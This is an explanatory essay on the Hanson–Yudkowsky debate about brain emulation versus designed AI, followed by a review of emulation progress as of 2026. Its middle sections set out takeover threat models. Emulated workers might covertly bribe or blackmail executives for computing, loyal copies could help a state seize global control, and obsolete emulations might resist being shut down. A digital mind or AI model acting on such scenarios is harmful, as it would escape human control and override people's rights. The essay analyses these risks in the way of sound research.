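In 2011 Hanson compared a mind to New York. An architect could easily find faults in the layout of the city's roads and subways, but he predicted that few people would move to a better-planned city built in the desert, because New York is valuable for its many people and the specific things they do.

His own experience of AI supported the same conclusion. He had seen researchers rearrange and rename a few old architectural ideas while their systems were limited by a lack of content, which academics had little incentive to supply.

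This view also gave Hanson a reason to favour emulation. People have a vast amount of useful knowledge and skill that machines would have to acquire. A designed AI would start with almost none, while a successful emulation would have all of it from the first day. In 2011 he called emulation the most likely way for the content of human minds to get into computers.

Yudkowsky responded by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains have almost the same areas as human brains, though some are smaller. Chimpanzees know things that people don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but they don't outperform humans in any branch of science. A fairly small difference in architecture had apparently enabled humans to acquire enormous amounts of content. Hanson thought the crucial difference might be social, since humans could share what they learned and build on it over generations.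 He also doubted that many more changes of such importance remained to be found.

Both men agreed that a capable mind needs a lot of knowledge. Yudkowsky pointed out that Hanson's argument also requires that there be "no master trick to learning or producing content". If there is such a trick, a machine that has it can gather knowledge for itself, and an emulation's head start matters much less. Yudkowsky's example was science, where one general method produced specialised knowledge in many fields. Hanson answered that studies of innovation mostly find small gains, and that employees are useful largely because they have learned particular jobs.

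### The argument over Cyc

Hanson and Yudkowsky both admired Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote before he started Cyc. Eurisko could modify its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used to find better rules. It improved itself for a while and then stopped making progress. Lenat concluded that it knew too little, and Hanson agreed. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, meaning abstract knowledge that lets a mind skip most of the possible solutions to a problem.

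Cyc was Lenat's attempt to supply the missing knowledge. In 1993 he and R. V. Guha wrote that content was the bottleneck in AI, and that researchers could get only so far by adjusting architectures that contained no knowledge. Hanson accepted that people could criticise Cyc's logical format, its choice of facts and its secrecy. But he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's collection, even if they used a different architecture, if knowledge was anywhere near as important as Lenat believed.

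Yudkowsky proposed testing his claim that Cyc knew nothing by replacing every English name in the program with a random string of characters and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well after such a change. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but he thought the rest of its apparent knowledge would vanish, because it depended on human readers knowing what the words meant. He said he would not fear Cyc even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of the Moon.

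Hanson replied that the test was unfair. If someone replaced every word you spoke or heard with a random string, you couldn't hold a conversation either, although you would know as much as before. Yudkowsky answered that a trainer could teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but could not explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. He added that a chimpanzee's mind was far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson said that researchers should pursue whatever weak abilities might lead to stronger ones, and that nobody yet knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was a good place to start.

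Hanson's objection shows that a system can fail the test even if it has a rich understanding of how things are related, because changing all the names breaks the connection between its words and the world. But Yudkowsky's underlying complaint still holds, because Cyc had no senses and could not act, so it had few such connections to break.

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to Cyc in 2011. Yudkowsky said it did not work as well as Eurisko even after many years of added knowledge, which counted against Lenat's theory. Hanson still found Cyc impressive. He said nobody had known how much knowledge would be enough, and Cyc apparently didn't have enough yet. That defence makes the theory very hard to refute, because its supporters can respond to any failure by asking for more facts. But Cyc's failure was only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's alternative, since nobody had built a successful mind from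 his ten insights either.

### A forecast without a date

On 18 November 2008 Hanson asked Yudkowsky for the analysis behind his belief that hand-coded AI was likely within a few decades. In a post earlier that day, Yudkowsky had explained why he avoided calculating when AI would arrive. When he was younger, he had used the growth of computing to predict when machines would match the brain. He stopped when he realised that a program that doesn't copy the brain's algorithms might need a completely different amount of computing power.

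He now thought that precise forecasts were possible only for problems whose parts are all predictable, such as the path of a moon rocket. For familiar kinds of project, people should look at how long similar projects took. For something truly new, as he considered AI to be, they could at best reach loose, qualitative conclusions.

Yudkowsky's argument supports that caution, because if hardware is sufficient and only insight is missing, the date depends on when people have certain ideas, which is very hard to predict. Hanson made this objection on 7 December, asking how many insights AI needed and how often they occurred. He did not find the record so far encouraging. Yudkowsky replied that people should first settle whether such insights exist, and then ask how soon somebody could find them.

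Even Yudkowsky's later estimate of ten insights does not settle which would come first. Hanson thought emulation would take two to six decades. To find ten insights in that time, researchers would need one every two to six years. Pearl's book on Bayesian networks, Yudkowsky's example of an insight of the right size, came out in 1988, 23 years before he made the estimate. If such insights came only once in 20 years, ten would take two centuries.

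One reader of *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* did not expect intelligence to come from copying a brain, but he thought steady progress in neuroscience set a rough upper limit on how long AI could take, somewhere in the 2070s. On that view, designed AI comes first if the insights it needs arrive before then, and otherwise emulation probably does.

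## Shulman's argument that emulations could also give one project a decisive lead

Hanson expected many groups to race to build the first emulation, with the winner little more than a year ahead of its rivals. Carl Shulman thought a year might be enough for a decisive lead. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a guest post of 22 November 2008, he argued that the first project with cheap ems could set copies of its own engineers to work on making ems cheaper still. If the copies succeeded quickly enough, the project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, much as Yudkowsky expected a designed AI to do.

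### Engineers who can be copied

Shulman supposed that a billion-dollar project would employ thousands of scientists and engineers of varying quality, who would learn a great deal by the time they had a working emulation. At first, running an em would cost more than hiring a person. The team would then reduce the cost until the computer time for an em engineer cost less than a human engineer's salary.

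From that point the project would have little reason to hire outsiders. It could run an em of a good engineer at high speed, have it study whatever it didn't know, and then copy it many times. The number of available computers would then limit progress, rather than the number of available experts.

Shulman thought a government could give the project a large share of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of ems at human speed. He considered it absurd to expect governments to leave a private firm alone, because they could use national security laws to seize its technology. A firm that escaped notice might pay for computers by having fast ems write music, books and games, which another company would sell online without revealing their source. Or it might secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives and persuade, bribe or blackmail them into providing server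 time.

### The model

Shulman described the process with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving the emulation's design. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing hardware the project has. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project therefore has h × e researchers, and each adds one researcher-year per year:

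ds/dt = h · e(s)

As knowledge grows, efficiency rises, so the same computers can run more ems, who add knowledge faster. Shulman treated the amount of hardware, h, as fixed in the short run. He wrote that steady doubling would require a very specific relationship between e and s, and a different one for each value of h. Improvement would "slow to a crawl" with much less hardware, while ten times more would bring "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". One reader was unsure how to interpret this and asked for equations.

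An example needs a formula for efficiency. Suppose that e is proportional to s^β, so that doubling the stock of research multiplies efficiency by 2^β. The numbers that follow are illustrative and are not Shulman's. Say that 3,000 people have worked for ten years, which makes the initial stock s₀ equal to 30,000 researcher-years, and that the project then obtains enough computers for 3 million ems at human speed. At their initial efficiency, the ems match all the earlier work in

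T₀ = s₀ / (h·e₀) = 30,000 / 3,000,000 = 0.01 years, or 3.65 days.

The time needed to multiply s by a factor x is T₀ · (x^(1−β) − 1) / (1 − β), or T₀ · ln x if β is 1. The table gives the results for x = 1,024.

| β | Gain in efficiency | Time with 3 million ems at the start | Time with ten times the hardware | Time for each further doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32-fold | 226 days | 23 days | Twice as long as the last |
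| 1 | 1,024-fold | 25 days | 2.5 days | The same as the last |
| 1.5 | 32,768-fold | 7 days | 17 hours | About a fifth shorter than the last |

If β is 0.5, efficiency first doubles in about a week, but a thousandfold gain takes 20 years. If β is 1.5, the formula reaches infinity after 7.3 days, so some limit on efficiency must stop the process before then.

Ten times the hardware divides all these times by ten but doesn't change the shape of the growth, so a process that was slowing down still slows down. Whether there is an explosion therefore depends on β and on how far efficiency can rise before it reaches a ceiling. At the ceiling, the number of ems stops growing and knowledge accumulates at a constant rate. Shulman was right in a narrower sense, since a particular doubling time requires a different relationship between e and s for each value of h.

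Hardware also matters in a race, because a project's lead over its rivals is measured in calendar time. With β at 0.5, the project in the example would use more than half of a one-year lead to become 32 times more efficient, but with ten times the hardware it would need about three weeks.

Shulman did not estimate β. Hanson expected large early savings, followed by savings that were much harder to find. This amounts to a β that starts high and falls, which would produce a burst of progress and then a slowdown. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models AI systems that do AI research and has the same threshold. It puts the counterpart of β between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Those figures come from AI software and may not hold for emulations.

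The model also treats 3 million ems working for a day as equal to about 8,000 people working for a year, but some research has to wait for earlier results. Fast ems would reduce this problem, because 3,000 ems running at a thousand times human speed do as much thinking as 3 million at human speed and can build on one another's work. They would still have to do experiments. For example, to check that an em that needs less computing power stays sane, the team would have to run it for a while on computers that could otherwise run researchers.

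### Spare hardware

The example assumes that one project can get enough computers for 3 million ems. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated that ems would begin to compete with human workers when about a million dollars' worth of computing could run one. At that price, 3 million ems would need $3 trillion of computers, far more than a secretive firm could buy. If a million dollars could run a thousand ems, the computers would cost $3 billion.

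The price of computing when emulation first works depends on which of the required technologies is ready last. If developers have everything else and are waiting for computers, the first em will need the largest machine they can afford, leaving little for copies. But computers may have been powerful enough for years while scientists worked out how to scan a brain or model its cells. In that case, developers could fill existing computers with ems almost as soon as the first one works. Forecasters call this surplus computing power a hardware overhang.

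Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, applied this reasoning to AI. Sandberg explained the argument in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If software is easy to write, human-level AI should arrive as soon as researchers can afford the hardware, and its growth will at first be limited by how fast computing grows. If software is hard to write, AI will arrive later, when there is plenty of spare hardware, and the takeoff may be very abrupt. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

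He thought software was probably the harder part, because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without an equally dramatic improvement in AI. He also doubted that extra staff would solve the problem, because 10,000 people working for one year probably could not do better than 1,000 people working for ten. That doubt also applies to Shulman's millions of ems.

Sandberg suggested that people worried about a late, sharp takeoff might try to bring about emulation earlier, while hardware still limited it. He added that this could fail if slow progress in neuroscience delayed emulation, because a hardware overhang would then build up for emulations too. So emulation does not guarantee a gradual transition.

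In 2014, Sandberg used a model to estimate roughly how likely each technology was to arrive last. He generated 100,000 scenarios by drawing random values for the required detail, the budget and the progress of each technology. Computing arrived last in 56 percent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. When he used older computing data, neuroscience arrived last in 51 percent.

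In the scenarios where computing arrived last, a million dollars would buy enough computing to run at most one em. In the others, the most common results were below a thousand ems, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10^16. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases, in which the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes late. Most of his inputs were his own guesses. The model gives good reason to think the surplus could be anything from nothing to enormous, but it is weak evidence of how likely each amount is.

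The amount of warning also depends on whether the obstacle is computing or neuroscience. If it is computing, people can watch emulations of small animals succeed for years before anyone can afford a human one. A breakthrough in neuroscience, however, may come after the public has decided the field is going nowhere.

### A first em that warns everyone

James Miller described a case with plenty of warning in "Billion Dollar Bots", a guest post published the same day as Shulman's. He expected the first em to be extremely expensive and very slow, perhaps taking ten seconds to think as much as a person does in one. A group with $300 million could rent idle computers, and if it needed only a thousand hours to show that the em worked, it could use about $3 billion worth of hardware. Miller thought many firms and rich people would accept a large loss for a place in the history books.

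After that, everyone would expect cheap ems within their lifetimes. On Miller's figures, an em at human speed would need $30 billion of hardware, so the cost would have to fall 30,000-fold to reach a million dollars. On the faster computing trend in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, this would take about 17 years. If developers also made the software a thousand times more efficient, it would take between five and six years. Rivals would have that long to catch up before an em became cheaper than an engineer, the point at which Shulman's argument begins.

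This did not reassure Miller. He thought governments would spend trillions of dollars on crash programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer that everyone go slowly and safely, yet each would gain by taking risks, whatever the other did. He hoped the United States would have such a large lead that China would not compete, but doubted it would.

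Hanson replied that there need not be a race. He thought Miller, Shulman and Yudkowsky were all assuming that people would believe they were in a total war and act accordingly. Even if Miller was right about governments, an expensive first em makes it much less likely that a small firm could take the world by surprise, though it makes a takeover by a well-funded state project easier to imagine.

### Whether cheap ems make research cheaper

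Hanson first responded that Shulman's model contained a basic economic confusion. A firm gains wealth by making something for less than its selling price, but that wealth does not necessarily help it find new ways to become wealthier. Other people with money can invest in research too.

When Yudkowsky objected that the leading project could use its ems as researchers, Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by using a resource one way instead of another. Suppose an em engineer costs $50,000 a year to run and other firms would pay $150,000 for its work. If the project keeps the em for its own research, it gives up $150,000 in revenue, as much as it would pay a human engineer. Cheap ems would therefore increase the project's wealth but not lower the cost of its research.

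Yudkowsky answered that the leader would get its ems "wholesale instead of retail" and that this advantage would compound. Hanson said that if buying wholesale from oneself were so valuable, firms would form large cooperatives to do it. But conglomerates tend to suffer from inefficient internal pricing and often do better after splitting up.

Hanson's reasoning works if the project can sell all the em labour it can produce. But in his own scenario, regulators and customers might take months or years to accept ems. Until they do, the project gives up little outside revenue by keeping an em in the laboratory, so it does get its research at the lower price. If it later rents its ems freely, rivals can hire the same engineers and its advantage shrinks.

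Hanson thought the leader would probably find the revenue from selling its technology irresistible. Shulman thought even a firm that cared only about profit would do better to wait, since it could greatly increase the technology's value while it was the only owner and would lose control of the design once it sold. Yudkowsky pointed out that many software companies sell services and keep their source code private. An em company could do the same and refuse any job that involved improving a competitor's ems.

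Miller also objected that a firm with a cheap design would have no financial advantage over a firm with an expensive one if investors expected the second firm to make a profit in the long run. The first firm would earn more from each dollar, but the second could raise all the money it wanted. Shulman replied that this depends on secure contracts. A firm on the verge of an intelligence explosion could promise lenders absurdly high interest, but if it succeeded, no court could make it pay. Money also may not be enough for the second firm to catch up, because it still has to discover the cheap design, and in Shulman's model the leader's ems could do decades of work in the months that this takes.

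### Loyal copies and national projects

Shulman also thought that ems would be unusually good at cooperating. In comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted with the posts, he imagined a project that scanned capable people who shared an ideology. Instead of hiring thousands of experts with various aims, the project would have millions of ems that began with identical aims. They could buy computers in several countries, lobby governments and make deals without the mistrust that usually breaks up cartels.

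In Shulman's more alarming scenario, a national government that controlled much of the world's computing hardware would scan only people of proven ability and loyalty. It could test copies to destruction, inspect their software and regularly replace them with fresh copies from saved data. Some copies would operate military robots and watch the population, while others improved the technology. Once they had built enough machinery, they could extend the government's control to the rest of the planet.

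Hanson doubted that such loyalty would be available. Profit-seeking projects would choose people who earned high wages and stayed sane as ems, few of whom would be pathologically loyal. He asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight or ideologues split into factions. He also thought it would take time to learn how to modify human nature.

He also thought leaks would limit any lead. Humans gained an enormous lead over chimpanzees because the two species could hardly share innovations, whereas farmers and industrialists copied one another and had much smaller leads. Shulman replied that a few months of secrecy might be enough and that organisations often manage it. The Manhattan Project had trouble keeping secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it was better at keeping them from the Nazis. If loyalties explain that difference, a staff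 of copies with the same loyalties should leak less than a human staff.

The argument became heated when it turned to governments. Hanson said that Shulman's comments about a leading power killing its rivals sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". He saw ems as a cost-lowering technology that firms and nations would adopt for ordinary reasons, unlike nuclear weapons, which are useful only for war. Shulman replied that he was not saying peace was impossible and that he favoured treaties with inspections. But he thought governments were less likely to allow uncontrolled development of ems than to let private citizens own nuclear missiles, since ems would end most human employment and upset the balance of military power.

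The next day Shulman used one of Hanson's assumptions to argue against him. In Hanson's scenario, competition drives em wages down to the cost of computer time, and investors keep most of the wealth. Shulman imagined a server farm with millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, who specialises in one programming language. A new language appears, copies of a programmer called Bob offer to do the work for less, and the Alices can no longer pay for their hardware. They know the owners will soon shut them all down. Other ems, who expect the same fate, have reason to help them resist.

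Shulman argued that either the Alices fight back and human investors lose their property, or ems are obedient enough to accept the deaths of their entire lineages. In the second case, a government could use the same obedience to take over the world.

Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk about life in an em economy, suggested that ems who were no longer useful could retire at a thousandth of their former speed for about a thousandth of the cost. The Alices would then have something to lose by rebelling, even if they were not totally obedient. Hanson also compared humans in such an economy to today's retirees, whom nobody kills for their savings because doing so would threaten institutions that everyone relies on. He assumed a competitive, lightly regulated economy as a reference point but did not rule out concentrations of power.

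### Superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explained why selfless ems might become common even if few people start out selfless. He defined a superorganism as a group of related ems who are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. Bees and ants are a biological precedent.

Such a group would be more productive. Human performance varies greatly with tiredness, boredom and distraction. A superorganism could save an em at its best, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this could multiply output several times for work that takes less than about an hour. The group could also try thousands of teaching methods or software changes on different copies, keep the best results and delete the rest. An em who cared only about its own survival would want to escape both procedures.

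In a market where wages barely cover computer time, even a modest advantage of this kind would drive other ems out of business. Shulman thought em economies might double every few weeks, so a country that banned the practice would risk falling behind one that allowed it.

Saved copies would also reduce the quarrels that Hanson expected. Members of a superorganism could agree to be replaced after a short period by a fresh copy from the same saved state, before their experiences changed their values. This would suit guards and officials better than researchers, because an em reset after months of work on a problem would lose what it had learned. The project could save a new version that kept the knowledge, but that version would also keep any change in values that came with it. Shulman proposed testing each version extensively, which would work only if the tests could detect disloyalty.

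It is also uncertain how many people would be willing to join. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the original body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Accepting deletion because a sibling copy will carry on is a further step. In a 2012 talk, Hanson described ems who make copies for an hour's errand and do not mind when those copies end, so he came to accept part of Shulman's premise. But someone who tolerates losing an hour of memory might still refuse to die for a government.

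Shulman argued that superorganisms would make wars more dangerous. He imagined a state that could destroy its enemy but would lose 90 percent of its own population in the retaliation. Self-interested citizens would regard this as a catastrophe. A superorganism could replace its losses by building more computers, so it might attack.

But the same ability could help rivals keep agreements. Two countries that distrusted each other could form inspection teams from copies loyal to each side, let them search everywhere, allow them only short public messages and reset them regularly to stop them passing on secrets. Enough such treaties would produce a single world authority, which Shulman, following Bostrom, called a singleton. His paper thus describes a way for emulations to unite the world without any one project having a decisive lead.

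### Emulation as a short stage before designed AI

Hanson said his 2008 scenario assumed emulations without any other kind of machine intelligence. Shulman asked when hand-coded AI would appear. He imagined an emulation that studied the relevant research for a hundred years in eight hours of ordinary time and then split into a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a person. In one month those copies would do about 83 million researcher-years of work. They could also experiment on working emulations to find out how human minds operate. Shulman asked whether Hanson's experience with AI really gave him reason to think they would fail to build a superhuman AI.

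Yudkowsky thought ems were "just people in silicon instead of carbon", so a society of ems would be like the present one, only faster, which he did not consider an intelligence explosion. Sandberg thought working emulations might provide the insights AI developers needed. He regarded this as fairly good news if it happened early, because a shortage of hardware would then slow the first AIs as well.

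Hanson expected that redesigning minds would remain very hard, though he allowed that such a wealthy society might manage it. Even his most pessimistic estimates are compatible with Shulman's argument. Researchers running a thousand times faster than humans would experience 372 years, the median implied by Hanson's survey, in about four and a half months. Slow experiments and shortages of computers would lengthen that, but ems could still be the most capable machines for only a short calendar time. Hanson could then be right that emulation comes first, and the leading emulation project could still use its ems to build the designed AI that Yudkowsky feared.

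## How far brain emulation has come since 2008

As of late 2026, nobody has faithfully emulated the whole brain of any animal, not even the roundworm *C. elegans* with its 302 neurons. But researchers have made large advances in all three technologies that Hanson's forecast depended on. They can map brains hundreds of times larger than the worm's, and their computers can run a simplified model with as many neurons as a human brain. They are furthest behind in measuring how living neurons behave, and they need those measurements to turn a map into a working model.

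In the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues reviewed progress since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. Dozens of specialists, including Sandberg, advised them.

### Mapping the wiring

In 2008 the worm was the only animal with a complete connectome, a map of its neurons and their connections. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A male fly's connectome followed in September 2026. Januszewski and Jain (2026) reported in *A connectomics milestone* that it has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, which makes it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the senses to the neurons that move the body.

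Software now traces most of each neuron through the microscope images, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Max Schons, a physician who led the 2025 review, wrote a companion essay about what remains to be done, *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). Schons calculates that a connectome would cost about $1 billion at $10 per neuron for a mouse or one cent per neuron for a human.

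Mammalian brains are harder to map partly because their neurons are larger and have more branches. A person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check a fly neuron and can need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. The largest detailed map of mammalian brain tissue is in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025). The map covers one cubic millimetre, or about 0.2 percent of a mouse's brain, and contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have checked only a small fraction of those neurons. Researchers have also mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and have fully checked 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons.

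In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200–300 million and human checking $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks that about five years and $100 million could be enough, partly because of expansion microscopy, in which a swelling gel enlarges the tissue about twentyfold so that ordinary light microscopes can show single synapses. Another technique gives each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins, so software can tell neighbouring neurons apart. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER also reduces human checking about 80-fold. Nobody has yet used these methods to map a whole mouse brain, so Schons's estimate is a projection.

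### A working model of a fly's brain

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu and colleagues built a computer model from the female fly's connectome. They treated each neuron as a simple unit that adds up incoming signals, lets the total decay over time, and fires if the total passes a threshold. They took the connections between neurons from the connectome and used the chemical each neuron releases to determine whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

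The team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and let the activity spread. The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to begin feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would make motor neurons fire, and the team confirmed this by using light to activate those neurons in living flies. When the team stimulated the model's touch-sensitive neurons instead, the activity spread to a small group of neurons that flies use to clean their antennae.

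This is some of the best evidence for Hanson's comparison between emulation and porting software. The team obtained correct predictions from a wiring map and one crude model of a neuron, without first working out a theory of how flies decide to eat. But Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was silent so that it would not interfere with the feeding response. The model did not fly, court or learn. Feeding and grooming are also fairly direct responses to a stimulus, so wiring may reveal more about them than about behaviour that depends on memory or mood.

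### A simulation with 86 billion neurons

Researchers at Fudan University in China have run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. They described it in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) and published the work in 2024. The model ran on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips also used for AI. One second of brain activity took between 65 and 119 seconds to compute, depending on how often the neurons fired. According to Schons, the team simulated about five minutes of activity, which would take about ten hours at the slowest speed.

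The Fudan team had no human connectome. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and such scans are far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation shows what large computers can do but gives little evidence about whether a model can reproduce a person's thinking.

Computing has roughly kept to the schedule in the 2008 roadmap. On the faster of the roadmap's two trends, a project could afford to track the firing of every neuron in a human brain by 2019. Schons estimates that doing this at full speed would take about 20,000 modern GPUs. Together they would perform 10^19 calculations per second, which is ten times the roadmap's figure. Sandberg and Bostrom expected memory to be a smaller obstacle than processing, but the processors in a large brain simulation are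 now idle most of the time, until data arrives from memory or from other processors.

### Why recordings of living neurons are the bottleneck

The worm C. elegans shows that faster computers would not be enough to emulate a brain. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, over six times as many as the worm has, and biologists have had the worm's connectome since 1986. They still cannot emulate the worm because they do not know which values to put into the equations that describe its neurons.

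Even a simple model of one neuron needs hundreds of values, for properties such as how easily it fires. Electron microscopes still reveal little about the molecules behind these properties, so researchers have to fit the model to recordings of real neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that all the main recording methods have improved:

| Method | What it detects | Neurons recorded at once, about 2008 | Neurons recorded at once, 2025 | Main limitation |
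|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | Electrical pulses | A few hundred | Several thousand | Samples few cells and damages tissue |
| Calcium imaging | Light from proteins that respond to calcium in active neurons | A few thousand | About a million in mouse cortex | Usually too slow to show single pulses |
| Voltage imaging | Light from proteins that respond to voltage | Hundreds | Tens of thousands in zebrafish larvae | Short recordings |

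Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at the same time. The best worm recordings capture about half the neurons when the worm is held still and under a third when it crawls, because its head swings too quickly for the software to follow.

Schons calculates that recording a human brain would require about 17 trillion measurements per second, or 200 for each neuron. The largest recordings in mice produce about 20 million per second. Recording capacity grew roughly a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, and at that pace it would take another 50 years to reach the human figure. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to keep whole-brain recording extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future.

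More recordings may not be enough to determine a model's settings either, because different settings can produce the same activity. Researchers also need to switch individual neurons on or off and observe what changes.

Researchers in the field plan to study small animals until they can predict how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules, and then apply the same rules to mammals. This requires recordings and a connectome from the same animal. In the mouse project, researchers recorded over 70,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, before they sliced the tissue, according to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, a companion paper. Google, Harvard and Janelia researchers have done something similar with the whole brain of a zebrafish larva, at a cost of more than $10 million since 2019. They released a preliminary version of the combined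 data in 2026.

Researchers still cannot deduce a neuron's behaviour from its shape. They would need to do so to emulate a person, because they would have to work mainly from a dead brain.

### Models that cannot learn

Most brain models keep their connections fixed. A living brain learns by changing them. Its synapses grow stronger or weaker over minutes and hours, and new ones form while others disappear over days and weeks. A model with fixed connections can respond to current input, but that input leaves no lasting trace.

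In the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong, treats the rules by which synapses change as the main uncertainty about emulation. An emulation whose synapses never changed might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. The rules are hard to discover because microscopes that show synapses in enough detail work only on dead tissue, so they cannot show the same synapse changing over several days. Sleep, hormones, genes and drugs also affect learning. djbinder expects an emulation with slightly wrong rules to resemble someone on long-term medication, recognisable but with altered emotions and learning.

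Hanson's test of talking to the emulation might not reveal this fault at first, because a model with fixed connections might get through a short exchange. But it could not learn on the job, as Shulman's engineers must. Emulations that could take over most human jobs therefore need more than the fly models researchers are now building.

### Flies with virtual bodies

In March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the start-up Eon Systems, shared a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the company claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body.

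Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more cautious. The team, which included Philip Shiu, combined the 2024 brain model with existing models of fly vision and the fly's body. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Eon controlled speed, turning, grooming and feeding with only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the leg movements.

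Staff at Eon Systems chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affected the body. The visual signals had little influence on what the fly did. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing. Eon wrote that the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tested how much a realistic walk reveals about the brain model behind it. They attached a worm's connectome to a fly's body. They randomly connected the fly's 148 body sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, and trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The combined model walked like a fly. They concluded that the trained network had learned to walk and that the worm's wiring had no biological meaning in the model.

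*The digital sphinx* also states that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well in place of the worm's brain. One reviewer asked for a test of this claim, and another suggested that the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm. The reviews, published with the paper, also criticised Eon for announcing its fly without a scientific paper or code.

The worm experiment is a good reason to discount the walking in Eon's video, where trained controllers also moved the legs. It is a weaker reason to doubt the 2024 predictions about feeding, because researchers checked those against particular neurons in living flies.

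### Costs and dates

Schons thinks researchers could emulate a fruit fly or a zebrafish larva within three to eight years, probably for about $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for around $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and a human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than he expects. The estimates are based on technology trends and conversations with specialists.

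In May 2026, the Allen Institute also estimated three to eight years for the small animals and put human emulation a few decades away. It employs one of Schons's co-authors, so the forecasts are not independent. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Sandberg's older median estimate of 2064 for the necessary technology.

Progress is slow partly because few people work on the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. More money would help. Schons doubts that AI will speed up every stage. Software can trace neurons faster, but tissue still takes time to prepare, and laboratory skills take years to acquire.

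Hanson's forecast for emulation could still prove correct. The early end of his range, 2028, now looks very unlikely, since nobody has finished emulating a fly. But Schons's central date falls in the middle of the range, and a 20-year delay would move it only to the late end, 2068.

His forecast that designed AI would take many decades, and perhaps centuries, now looks much less accurate. djbinder expects human-level AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, which would put it well before Schons's date for emulation.

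The first human emulation may also differ from the kind Hanson had in mind. Schons expects developers to combine data from many brains into a generic human rather than copy a particular person and their memories. Hanson valued the ready-made knowledge that emulations would have, and it is unclear how much of it a composite brain would keep.

### Whether emulation could still matter

If human-level AI comes first, it might help people finish emulation soon afterwards. djbinder thinks this would still take at least about a year, because much of the work is physical. Learning how neurons change would take 3 to 12 months, since lab-grown neurons need 1 to 3 months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take 2 to 4 months, and so would scanning a human brain. These steps mostly have to happen in order, so they would take 7 to 20 months in total even if nothing goes badly wrong.

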